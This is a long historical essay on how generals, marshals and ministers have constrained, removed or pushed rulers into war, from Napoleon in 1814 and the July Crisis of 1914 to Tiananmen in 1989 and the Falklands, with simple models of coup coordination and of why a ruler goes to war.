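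Brauchitsch rejected Rundstedt's proposals for months and refused to forward his memorandum to Hitler. On 17 February Manstein, who was about to leave for another command, dined with Hitler and explained the idea to him. A week later the General Staff issued a final plan that moved the whole weight of the attack to the south. Brauchitsch had therefore delayed both the offensive and the change of plan that did most to make it succeed. He obstructed the offensive to restrain Hitler, but his opposition to the new plan was an ordinary professional disagreement.

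The delay also misled the Allies. On 10 January a German aircraft carrying parts of the existing plan made a forced landing in Belgium. According to HistoryNet, the papers strengthened the French high command's belief that the main thrust would come through northern Belgium. When the attack came, Germany conquered the Netherlands in five days, Belgium in eighteen and France in forty-six.

The generals may well have been right to object to attacking in November 1939, when the army was weaker and the plan was different. The British official history concludes that the amateur Hitler had judged the situation correctly and the professionals had misread it, which is fair for the attack in May 1940. The postponement the generals wanted gave Hitler his greatest victory, and that victory left them with much less credibility the next time they warned him.

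### Napoleon's marshals, April 1814

Allied armies entered Paris on 31 March 1814. Napoleon was at Fontainebleau, about 60 kilometres away, gathering what remained of his army. On 3 April he told his Guard that he would march on the capital, and the soldiers cheered. By then the French Senate had voted to depose him.

The next day several marshals, among them Michel Ney and Étienne Macdonald, told Napoleon that they would not march. In the best-known version, he said that the army would obey him, and Ney replied that it would obey its generals. This exchange comes from later memoirs, which disagree about who said what. Napoleon drew up an abdication in favour of his young son that same day, and the march never took place.

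The marshals' refusal probably did change Napoleon's decision. The Allies around Paris greatly outnumbered him and a rival government was already forming there, but he had known both facts on 3 April, when he still meant to attack. The defection of Marshal Auguste Marmont's corps cannot explain the first abdication, because its generals did not lead it into the Allied lines until that night. The defection did end any remaining hope that Napoleon's son would succeed him, and Napoleon abdicated unconditionally on 6 April.

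The marshals refused together, so Napoleon could not simply replace one with another. They also risked less than most officers who defy a ruler, because the new government could protect them. They kept their ranks and titles under the restored monarchy. Ney was executed by firing squad in December 1815 for rejoining Napoleon that year, not for the earlier refusal.

Nobody tested Ney's claim that the army would obey its generals. Marmont's soldiers did follow their generals, but they marched at night without knowing where they were going, and they mutinied at Versailles when they found out.

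### Xu Qinxian, May 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite Chinese force based near Beijing, when Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law on the capital during the Tiananmen Square protests. Xu had no group of marshals supporting him. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reported that a six-hour recording of his secret 1990 court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025.

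On the afternoon of 18 May, Xu left hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone, and went to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. His superiors ordered him to send 15,000 armed men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles by 20 May. His testimony, translated in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), shows that he went from the mildest form of resistance almost to the most open during that one meeting.

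He first asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, and learned that they were heavy machine guns. He then objected that this was a political movement, which the leadership should deal with by political means, or with the police if it had to use force. He suggested that if the army had to come, it should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He wanted the Politburo, the government and the Central Military Commission to discuss the matter, and said that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could discuss it too. Finally, he told his superiors that he was unwilling to take part and that they could dismiss him, just as they could appoint him.

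Under pressure, Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, the party's representative in its command, but said he would not lead the troops himself. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to do so, and he began giving instructions for the move. But Yang Shangkun, who managed the affairs of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him, according to Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*.

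The recording does not establish exactly what Xu said. Prosecution witnesses claimed he had argued that the state, not the party, should issue such an order. Xu denied it, but he had reason to play down his words, just as officers testifying against a disgraced colleague had reason to exaggerate them. Torigian thinks Xu mentioned the legislature but probably did not question the party's command of the army. Both sides agreed that he had objected, passed on the order and declined to lead.

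Xu's lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" and distinguished it from obstructing the troops. Xu went to prison for five years, a sentence that *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* describes as relatively lenient.

Xu's refusal hardly delayed the troops. The 38th Group Army set out without him. He recorded a deployment of 50,000 troops in his notes of the briefing, so the leadership would have had 35,000 others even if his whole army had stayed in its barracks. Crowds of Beijing residents blocked the troops' way into the city centre on 20 May and delayed them by two weeks. The troops forced their way through on the night of 3 June, and by the next day they had killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some of the estimates that The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* mentions.

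Xu could have stopped the operation only by changing other people's minds. Torigian suggests that he may have hoped the leadership would pause, or may simply have made a moral choice without expecting much to come of it. He had little chance of swaying other commanders because Yang removed him within hours, before they could conclude that it was safe to refuse too. The court martial then showed them the punishment for refusing. Seven retired generals wrote a letter calling for a peaceful solution, but they had no troops to withhold.

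Xu did avoid taking part in the killing, and he told the court that he had feared such bloodshed. The recording of his trial may also give his refusal influence it lacked in 1989. By June 2026 it had drawn more than a million views on YouTube, according to HeadTopics' *Impact of the Release of the Trial Video of Xu Qinxian*. Chinese officers who see it could take Xu as an example or as a warning.

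### Hitler's demolition order, March 1945

On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies on the Rhine and the Oder, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy could use. The order divided the work between the army and the Gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional chiefs. German troops blew up many bridges, but most of the factories, mines and power stations survived.

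Albert Speer, the armaments minister, took much of the credit. He had objected to such destruction in a memorandum before Hitler issued the order, and afterwards he travelled through western Germany urging Gauleiters, generals and industrialists not to carry it out. On 30 March he obtained a second order from Hitler that put his ministry in charge of the industrial demolitions and allowed it to "paralyse" plants instead of destroying them. This could mean removing and hiding a few essential parts. Speer had long defended this method by arguing that Germany would need the plants again when it recaptured the territory.

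The second order is good evidence that Speer changed the policy. His account of his motives and importance is much less reliable. He first gave it at Nuremberg, where he was on trial for his life, and expanded it in a 1969 memoir. In 2003 the historian Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to another memorandum, dated 18 March 1945, in which Speer urged Hitler to throw all available forces into a last defence of the Rhine and the Oder. This recommendation makes it very unlikely that Speer's main aim was to spare the country.

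Many other people also had reasons to save the plants. Owners wanted to keep their property, workers their jobs, and mayors their water and electricity. The Allies often arrived before anyone could lay the charges, and in many places orders from Berlin no longer got through. Hitler could send other troops to enforce his orders only where he still had them, and by April he could not replace every reluctant engineer in Germany.

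The demolitions had to be carried out separately at thousands of sites, and a manager could save his own plant without anyone else's help by doing nothing. Speer mainly made this safer, because after 30 March a manager who had only hidden a few parts could show a ministry instruction to any party official who accused him of sabotage.

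## The threat of removal

A single manager could defy Hitler's demolition order, but insiders who want to remove a ruler have to act together. The threat of removal restrains a ruler only if he believes that a defeat would lead them to do that. The belief is plausible, since there were 244 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2021, and more autocrats have lost power through coups than in any other way.

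### Why each insider waits for the others

Suppose that an insider would gain G if a plot succeeded and lose L if it failed, and that staying loyal costs him nothing. Let p be his estimate of the chance that enough others will join for the plot to succeed. He joins only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, he needs a better than even chance. But a successful plotter may get a better post, and a failed one may get prison or a firing squad. If the loss is ten times the gain, p must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. An insider who thinks the plot has a 90 percent chance of success should still stay at home.

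A ruler can therefore survive even when everyone around him wants him gone. Suppose a plot needs three ministers, and each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that each of the other two is ready to act. The chance that both are ready is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so nobody acts, even if all three are ready. Asking a colleague is dangerous, because he might report the conversation.

A visible defeat raises all three estimates at once. If each minister now thinks there is a 97 percent chance that each colleague is ready, the chance that both are ready is about 94 percent, which is above the threshold. A secret report of the same defeat would have much less effect, because a minister who read it would not know whether his colleagues had. Even after a public defeat, all three may keep waiting if each expects the others to. Plotters therefore look for an occasion when everyone can act together,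 such as a meeting or a vote.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous for an insider if the ruler's enemies are likely to win and to punish those who stood by him. Suppose the insider would now lose five times as much by staying loyal as he would gain from a successful plot. He then joins the plot if p is above 5/11, or about 0.45, which is half the earlier threshold.

### The threat behind power-sharing

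Svolik (2012) distinguishes a dictator's conflict with the masses from his conflict with the elites who rule with him, which is a problem of power-sharing. No court can enforce bargains between a dictator and his allies, so both sides ultimately rely on violence.

Svolik's earlier paper, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, presents a formal model in which a dictator can use his position to take power from his allies, who try to deter him by threatening a coup. The result can be a contested dictatorship, in which the allies' threat is credible and limits what the dictator can take, or an established dictatorship, in which he has gained so much power that they can no longer credibly threaten him.

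The model concerns power grabs, but allies who can remove a ruler for taking too much power can also remove him for losing a war. A moderate defeat may raise p above the threshold in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one p starts so low that even a disastrous defeat may not. This fits Weeks's finding that unconstrained leaders were far more likely to survive defeat.

The insiders' main difficulty may be a lack of opportunity to act, however, rather than uncertainty about one another. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that the credibility of a rebellion depends on the allies' political opportunities, not on whether they can coordinate their beliefs. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) make a related point in a review of this research, arguing that a ruler truly shares power only if he would be harmed by breaking the arrangement. Rivals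 with armed force of their own can impose that harm even where institutions are weak. An insider judging his chances must therefore consider what his colleagues could do as well as what they think.

### Beck and the September conspiracy, 1938

In the spring of 1938, Beck began sending memoranda against Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia. On 5 May he argued that France had the best army in Europe, that Britain would fight beside it, and that Japan was too busy in China to help Germany. On 29 May he called Czechoslovakia's existence "intolerable" and accepted that Germany might have to eliminate it by war, but he thought Germany could not take the risk before 1940. When Brauchitsch showed Hitler the first memorandum in July, Hitler dismissed its "childish calculations".

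Beck at first blamed Hitler's advisers, especially Keitel. By June he understood that Hitler himself wanted the war, and he urged Brauchitsch to have the senior generals threaten to resign together. He wrote that military action would be impossible if they all acted together. Threatening to resign is much safer than attempting a coup, but it also depends on many people taking part, since Hitler could easily replace one general but not all of them. Most of the generals thought war that year was very risky, but many found Beck's arguments flawed, and none would confront Hitler with a refusal. Even Manstein, Beck's protégé, wrote to him in late July urging him to stay at his post and trust Hitler.

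Beck resigned alone on 18 August. Hitler asked him to keep the resignation secret and promised him a field command, which he never received. Beck agreed to keep it secret, so other officers could not learn from it that someone of his rank was willing to break with Hitler.

A more dangerous plan was already forming around Hans Oster, the deputy head of military intelligence. It involved Halder, who succeeded Beck, and Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district. The commander of the division at Potsdam and the head of the Berlin police were also in the plot, so the conspirators, unlike Beck, had armed men near the government. They planned to send a raiding party to storm the Reich Chancellery. Some conspirators wanted to arrest Hitler and others to kill him.

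The conspirators intended to act only if Hitler went to war. If he had ordered an attack while Britain and France were ready to fight, every officer would have seen at the same moment that he was leading Germany into a war it would probably lose. The conspirators sent word of the plot to London and asked for a firm public warning. Instead, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich on 30 September that Germany could have the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Without a war, the conspirators had no occasion to act, and Hitler's triumph made soldiers less likely to follow them.

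Nobody knows whether they would have gone through with it. Much of the detail comes from survivors who testified or wrote after the war, when having plotted against Hitler was a source of pride. Halder's conduct the following spring does not suggest that he was waiting for a chance to act against Hitler. In *Raymond Geist's Report on his Conversation with Franz Halder* (Geist 1939), the American consul in Berlin told Washington that Halder had said the army was bound to support Hitler whatever happened. Halder may have been careful with a foreign diplomat, but he was frank enough to say that the army did not want war. Geist concluded that the army was strongly opposed to war but entirely subordinate to Hitler.

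The conspiracy could not have restrained Hitler in 1938, because he did not know about it. Plotters have to hide their intentions to stay alive, so the threat of a plot deters a ruler only if he believes that defeat generally produces plots. Hitler showed little sign of believing this. He wanted to attack Czechoslovakia but accepted a settlement. British and French preparations for war and Mussolini's offer to mediate explain this better than Beck's memoranda do.

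### The Grand Council and the king, July 1943

Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943, and Allied aircraft bombed Rome on 19 July. Every Italian leader knew of both events and knew that the others did too. The Fascist Grand Council met on the evening of 24 July, for the first time since December 1939.

Dino Grandi, a former foreign minister, had prepared a motion asking the king to resume command of the armed forces and his other constitutional powers. Grandi had shown it to colleagues and collected support before the meeting, so many members arrived knowing that others would back it. In the early hours of 25 July, 19 of the 28 members voted for it, including Ciano, Mussolini's son-in-law.

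The Council could only advise, and Mussolini seems to have believed that he could carry on. That afternoon he went to see King Victor Emmanuel, who told him that Badoglio would replace him as prime minister. Military police arrested him as he left. The king and several generals had been preparing the arrest before the Council met, so the vote may have affected the timing more than the outcome, but it let the king act on a request from the Fascist party's own leaders.

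The king's powers mattered because, once he had dismissed Mussolini, an officer could obey the lawful prime minister without having to estimate how many others would join a rebellion. The Fascist militia put up no serious resistance. Hitler had removed the equivalent danger in August 1934, when he took over the presidency after President Hindenburg died. After that, no German official could legally dismiss him, and an officer who turned against him also broke an oath sworn to him by name.

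Voting against Mussolini was dangerous even though the motion passed. German forces freed him in September and made him head of a new state in northern Italy. A court there condemned the members who had voted for the motion, most of them in their absence. A firing squad shot five of the six in custody, including Ciano, in January 1944.

Mussolini's removal led to a change of military policy, since Badoglio's government signed an armistice with the Allies on 3 September 1943. But the removal came three years after Italy entered the war. Mussolini had faced the same threat from the council and the king in June 1940, and he went to war anyway because he expected to be on the winning side within months.

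### Khrushchev's colleagues, October 1964

An earlier attempt to remove Khrushchev, in June 1957, failed even though most of the Presidium supported it. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could remove him, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow. The Committee backed Khrushchev, and he drove his main opponents out of the leadership.

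In 1964 Brezhnev and his colleague Nikolai Podgorny spent months sounding out Central Committee members before they moved against Khrushchev. Khrushchev's guards answered to the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, who was also in the plot. Khrushchev heard a warning through his son and did little about it. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned him at his holiday house on the Black Sea and called him back to Moscow. Khrushchev faced two days of criticism in the Presidium and gave in, and on 14 October the Central Committee accepted his retirement.

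Khrushchev's leniency also made him easier to remove, because it lowered the penalty for a failed attempt. The men who lost in 1957 got minor posts or retirement, whereas Stalin would probably have had them shot. By the formula above, if the loss is only twice the gain, an insider needs p to exceed two-thirds instead of 0.91.

Foreign adventures were among the charges against Khrushchev but do not seem to have been the main ones. His colleagues complained mostly that he bullied them, ignored collective decisions and repeatedly reorganised the government. In the Presidium, Alexander Shelepin also attacked his handling of crises over Suez, Berlin and Cuba. Dmitry Polyansky prepared a long indictment accusing him of bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba. The leadership did not present that document to the Central Committee, where Suslov gave the main speech and concentrated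 on Khrushchev's style of rule and domestic mistakes.

The plotters may have kept quiet about Cuba because they had approved the missile deployment themselves, or because a public quarrel would have helped the United States and China. But Khrushchev stayed in office for two years after the missile crisis, which also suggests that Cuba mattered less. His division of the party into industrial and agricultural branches in November 1962 reduced the authority of regional party secretaries, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. Because so many officials shared this grievance, each plotter could more easily believe that the others would join. A successor could conclude that interfering with officials' careers was more dangerous than taking risks abroad.

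### What happens to leaders after wars

Single cases cannot show how often defeat leads to removal. *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans 2004) examined leaders in office between 1919 and 1999 to test whether war always leaves the leader who decides on it worse off, as many theories assume it does the country. It found that leaders can fight a war without shortening their time in office, and that defeat is dangerous mainly for non-democratic leaders. The study used survival analysis, which estimates how an event such as a lost war changes a leader's chance of soon losing office, given the time already served.

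Losing office is also much worse for a dictator than for a democratic leader. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Alexandre Debs and Goemans (2010) used Archigos, a database of how leaders entered and left power and what happened to them afterwards. They found that about 41 percent of autocrats went into exile, went to prison or died violently within a year of losing office, compared with about 7 percent of democratic leaders. Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow generals removed him within days of Argentina's surrender in the Falklands in 1982, and he later went to prison for his conduct of the war.

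According to these results, dictators are more likely than democrats to fall after a defeat, and they suffer more when they do. Debs and Goemans conclude that these risks make dictators less careful about war, although the opposite might seem more likely. In their model, two leaders bargain over a dispute, and each can make a concession or fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both countries would prefer to war. But a leader who expects to lose office, and perhaps his life, over a poor settlement will demand better terms. If both leaders are in that position, there may be no terms both can accept. Debs and Goemans therefore expect leaders to make peace more readily when their tenure depends less on the outcome and losing office is less dangerous. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of dictatorship take part in more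 wars and helps explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

### Can fear of removal make a ruler reckless?

Weeks thinks the threat of removal makes rulers cautious, whereas Debs and Goemans think it can make them fight. Both can be right, depending on how safe the ruler would be if he stayed at peace. Suppose he cares only about keeping office. Let C be his chance of keeping it without a war, V his chance after a victory and D his chance after a defeat. He gains from fighting if his chance of winning is above

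(C − D) / (V − D)

The table applies this to three rulers, with invented numbers.

| Ruler | Keeps office at peace | After victory | After defeat | Fights if his chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, but insiders punish defeat | 95% | 98% | 20% | 96% |
| Secure, and safe even after defeat | 95% | 98% | 90% | 63% |
| Already in danger | 40% | 90% | 20% | 29% |

The threat of removal restrains a ruler only if he can avoid removal by staying at peace. The first ruler, the one Weeks has in mind, has almost nothing to gain from victory and a great deal to lose from defeat, so he fights only when he is nearly certain to win. Insiders would punish the third ruler just as severely for a defeat, but he will probably fall even at peace, so he should fight even when he will probably lose.

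The statistical evidence is mixed, and the kind of removal seems to matter. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises, which counts against the idea that leaders in trouble usually start wars to distract the public. Their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, separated regular removal, such as losing an election or a vote, from removal by force. Leaders who feared regular removal were less likely to start conflicts, but those who feared a coup or a revolt were more likely to. A leader facing an election usually risks a comfortable retirement by going to war, while one facing a coup may already be in danger of losing his life. He can also use a war to send restless troops away from the capital.

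If this is right, the fear most common among dictators is the one most likely to make them aggressive. But nobody can observe a leader's fear, so Chiozza and Goemans had to estimate the risk of removal from the leader's circumstances. Some of those circumstances, such as a quarrel with a neighbour that has brought the army into politics, could cause both coups and wars. Their finding also concerns rulers who are in danger before any war begins, so it does not contradict the claim that a secure ruler will avoid a war if his colleagues would remove him for losing it.

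Fear of removal is most likely to do harm once a war is going badly. If a ruler would lose office after a poor settlement just as surely as after a defeat, he has a reason to fight on while he still has any chance of winning. Goemans developed this argument in *War and Punishment* (2000), using Germany in the First World War as his main case. He argues that leaders of partly repressive regimes can expect severe punishment after even a moderate loss, because they can neither crush their opponents nor retire safely. They may therefore take greater risks when they learn that they are losing. A highly repressive ruler can settle because he can hold on to power after a limited defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991.

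In February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war two months later. Goemans's theory explains why German leaders would take such a gamble. But the navy had promised that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, and this mistaken forecast may have mattered as much as the leaders' fear of the consequences at home.

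Mussolini had a similar choice on 19 July 1943, the day of the air raid on Rome, when he met Hitler at Feltre in northern Italy. Vittorio Ambrosio, the chief of the Italian armed forces' general staff, pressed him to tell Hitler that Italy could not go on fighting, but Mussolini did not. He may have feared Germany's response, and with reason, since German troops occupied much of Italy after the armistice that September. But he also had little hope of staying in power if Italy made peace, and he kept the country in the war until others removed him.

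## When generals and their plans push a ruler towards war

Halder, Ogarkov and Xu Qinxian all tried to hold a ruler back, but officers in similar positions have also urged war. Insiders who limit a ruler's choices don't necessarily make him more peaceful, and sometimes they prevent him from choosing peace. Planners can deny him a limited war by never planning one, just as they can deny him an invasion. A war minister with the power to bring down a cabinet can use it against one that seeks peace as well as one that seeks war.

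### Nicholas II and the Russian mobilisation, July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The next day Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, demanded mobilisation against Serbia, according to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*. Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war with Serbia and had clashed with Conrad over it, so his death removed one of the people best placed to prevent one. The foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, wanted to secure German support and present Serbia with demands first. Germany promised unconditional support on 5 July. By 7 July, about a week after Conrad's demand, every minister at the joint council except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, had come to agree with Conrad on war and favoured demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse.

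Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia hoped that mobilising only part of his army would warn Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists, equipping them and moving them to the frontier by train. A partial mobilisation would have covered the thirteen army corps that were to fight Austria-Hungary and left out the troops facing Germany.

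The Russian army had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had become chief of the general staff only a few months earlier, first told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that it could be done, but his subordinates then persuaded him that it could not. In a conversation printed in *Russian Mobilization*, an official told the French ambassador that the senior officers thought a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one, leaving Russia unable to defend its western frontier if Germany joined in. Both mobilisations needed the same railways and many of the same officials. If Russia began with a partial mobilisation and then switched to a general one, its trains and reservists would be in the wrong places.

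Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War* describes how Nicholas signed two decrees on the morning of 29 July, one for each kind of mobilisation. He predicted in a telegram to his cousin, Wilhelm II of Germany, that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me", as quoted in Artdaily's *Remembering World War I*. That evening he allowed general mobilisation to go ahead, then cancelled it after a friendly telegram from Wilhelm.

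The war minister, Yanushkevich and Sazonov were all appalled. Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to see the tsar in person, and promised to smash his own telephone if Nicholas agreed, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation. On the afternoon of 30 July, Nicholas told Sazonov that he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov insisted, and Nicholas gave way.

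This episode passes the three tests for a constraint better than most of the cases in which officers tried to prevent a war. Nicholas had cancelled general mobilisation the night before, and reversed himself after a day of pressure. But Sazonov, who finally persuaded him, was a civilian, and his argument was partly diplomatic, since he now thought war with Germany was unavoidable.

The Tsar's officers told him that partial mobilisation, his preferred option, was unworkable, which left him to choose between full mobilisation and none. Had he thought that doing nothing was safer than threatening Germany, he would have responded to the same technical objection by keeping the army at home. Whether losing a middle option leads to war therefore depends on which extreme the ruler prefers.

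### Moltke and the railway timetable

The chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was the nephew of the field marshal who had defeated France in 1871. He had accepted the post in 1906 only on condition that Wilhelm stay out of military affairs, according to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*.

On 29 July, Moltke (1914) sent the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, an assessment of the crisis, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. He predicted that Austria-Hungary would have to mobilise its whole army against Russia, that Germany would have to support its ally, and that France would then join Russia. He expected the war to destroy most of European civilisation for decades. But he also warned that Germany's position was getting worse by the day, because its neighbours were already preparing. On 30 July he urged Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, to mobilise against Russia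 at once, while Bethmann Hollweg was pressing Vienna to consider mediation. By Conrad's later account, Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, asked whether Moltke or Bethmann was in charge in Berlin.

Moltke was in a hurry because his war plan required most of the German army to invade through Belgium, defeat France within six weeks and then turn east before Russia was ready. Once Russia began mobilising, each day that Germany waited used up part of those six weeks (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). The plan also called for a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, which "left no room for political solutions", according to 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016). Russia could mobilise and keep negotiating for weeks, but German mobilisation meant invading Belgium almost immediately.

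On 1 August Wilhelm ordered mobilisation. A telegram from his ambassador in London then seemed to offer British and French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was overjoyed and told Moltke to march the whole army east, as HistoryNet recounts. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and Wilhelm said bitterly that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. The historian Barbara Tuchman, quoted by Chicago Boyz (2018), describes a schedule that had taken a year to prepare, with 11,000 trains running at ten-minute intervals.

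A railway line that carries one train every ten minutes can carry 144 a day. At that rate, 11,000 trains would take 76 days on one line but just over six days on twelve. A fast deployment therefore needs many lines that lead to the right frontier. Sending the army somewhere else requires new timetables for different lines, and if half as many lines lead there, the deployment takes twice as long.

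Austria-Hungary's planners could reroute trains without losing much time only until a certain date, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's part in the war. When Conrad decided to send his Second Army against Russia instead of Serbia, his railway officers told him it was too late. Most of that army went to the Serbian frontier first and reached the Russian front weeks later.

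Moltke's main deployment, however, had not begun on 1 August. When Hermann von Staab, the head of the German railway division, learned after the war what Moltke had told Wilhelm, he was so offended that he wrote a book to refute it. According to Weapons and Warfare, he calculated that with notice on 1 August he could have moved four of the seven German armies to the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. Staab was defending his own department, and nobody ever tested his schedule. Still, his figures suggest that the switch would have been possible, but slow and risky.

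Moltke also objected that France could attack from behind if most of the German army went east. Wilhelm could have disputed this judgement about risk more easily than a railway timetable. Tuchman reports that within six months Moltke himself thought attacking France first had been a mistake. Some of his colleagues welcomed mobilisation rather than reluctantly following a schedule. When it came, Bavaria's military representative in Berlin saw beaming faces in the War Ministry and officers shaking hands in the corridors.

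After Moltke refused, Wilhelm still ordered the army to stay out of Luxembourg that evening, and lifted the order only after King George V replied that there had been a misunderstanding. Because the British offer did not exist, nobody can know whether Wilhelm would have overruled Moltke. The general staff had limited him more in April 1913, when it stopped preparing a separate plan for deployment in the east. The option he lost then was a smaller war rather than peace, because he still intended to fight Russia.

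### Japan in 1941

No one man ruled Japan in 1941. The emperor, Hirohito, was formally the supreme commander, but he normally approved what the government and the armed services had already agreed. The army and navy general staffs reported to him, not to the cabinet. Tojo Hideki, who became prime minister in October 1941, was a general with no authority over the navy.

A rule restored in 1936 required Japan's army and navy ministers to be serving officers, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another. In January 1937 the army used this power to stop General Ugaki Kazushige from forming a government. In July 1940 the army minister, Hata Shunroku, resigned to bring down the cabinet of Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral who had resisted an alliance with Germany. The next government signed the alliance in September.

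Neither the Japanese army nor the navy could overrule the other, so they often agreed by combining their aims. The army was fighting in China and regarded the Soviet Union as its main future enemy. The navy looked south, towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and used the prospect of war with the United States to justify its share of steel and money. On 2 July 1941 a conference in the emperor's presence approved both preparations against the Soviet Union and an advance into southern Indochina. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder calls this kind of bargain "logrolling". Each group gets the project it cares about most, and the country ends up with more enemies than any one group would have chosen.

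After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina that month, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years. Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, argued that if Japan was going to fight, it had to do so before its stocks ran down. On 6 September another imperial conference set early October as the deadline for diplomacy.

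The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, wanted an agreement with Washington, which would have required taking troops out of China. Tojo, then army minister, refused to withdraw them. Several admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war, but the navy minister, Oikawa Koshiro, would not say so plainly and left the decision to Konoe. The navy would have found it hard to defend its budget if it had admitted that it could not fight the United States. Konoe resigned on 16 October.

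Hirohito had the new cabinet under Tojo reconsider whether to go to war. At a conference that began on 1 November and lasted into the night, the finance and foreign ministers challenged the case for war. The navy supported war after obtaining a promise of more steel. The two civilian ministers then gave way, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Japan had more people with a veto than almost any dictatorship described so far, yet it still chose a war that many of them expected to lose if the war lasted. A veto keeps a country on its current course unless people agree to change it, which usually favours peace when the country is at peace. But in October 1941 Japan was already at war in China and was running out of oil. The army could veto a withdrawal from China, and no one used a similar veto to stop an attack on the United States.

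### Argentina in 1982

General Leopoldo Galtieri, Admiral Jorge Anaya and Basilio Lami Dozo of the air force made up Argentina's junta in 1982. Anaya was the keenest of them to seize the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. He helped Galtieri replace Roberto Viola as president in December 1981, and many historians believe that Galtieri promised to support the seizure in return. No written agreement has come to light, but the timing is consistent with a deal. In mid-December, a week before Galtieri took office, Anaya told one of his vice-admirals to plan a landing.

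In January the junta ordered joint planning for a landing later in the year. By then Britain would have withdrawn its patrol ship from the area, and Argentina would have received more of the Exocet anti-ship missiles it had ordered from France. But in March, Argentine scrap-metal workers landed from a naval transport on the British island of South Georgia and set off a diplomatic dispute. On 26 March the junta decided to invade at once, before Britain could send reinforcements. Argentine troops landed on the Falklands on 2 April.

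Domestic trouble may explain why Galtieri and Lami Dozo agreed to the invasion better than it explains why Anaya proposed it. Galtieri's government faced a recession and growing protests, which made a popular war attractive. But Anaya's navy had been planning the invasion for months, and the largest demonstration took place on 30 March, after the junta had made its decision.

Shared power also made it harder to back out. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to negotiate a settlement in April and found that Galtieri could not promise a withdrawal without the agreement of the other services and his own senior generals. Any of them could block a concession as too generous. After a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, killing 323 men, the navy, which had pressed hardest for the invasion, kept its main surface ships near the coast and left much of the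 fighting to the army and the pilots.

Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June, and the army's generals forced Galtieri out three days later. The threat of removal had not deterred him, because the junta expected Britain to accept the loss of the islands. In 1986 Argentina's highest military court sentenced Anaya to fourteen years in prison, Galtieri to twelve and Lami Dozo to eight, which suggests that fellow officers blamed the navy's commander most.

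### The generals who planned Barbarossa

Hitler decided to invade the Soviet Union without having to bargain with his generals or be pushed by them. Halder had begun studying an attack in early July 1940, weeks before Hitler told his commanders on 31 July that he wanted one. The same army leaders had opposed the western offensive in 1939, but its success made them more confident in Hitler and in themselves.

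Megargee explains how the planners reached their forecast of eleven to fourteen weeks, which included three weeks for rest and resupply. Besides Stalin's purges, they considered the Red Army's poor performance in Poland and, at first, in Finland. They paid less attention to how quickly Soviet officers had learned from their mistakes and defeated the Finns. German intelligence also overestimated the number of Soviet units near the frontier by 30 to 50 percent, so the planners thought they could destroy most of the Red Army there.

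The objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 km from the starting lines, and Soviet railways used a different gauge from German ones. Stocks of men, equipment and ammunition were barely enough for the short campaign the generals expected. Halder's staff responded by planning to win quickly and rely on trucks, though sceptical planners would have seen these problems as a reason not to invade.

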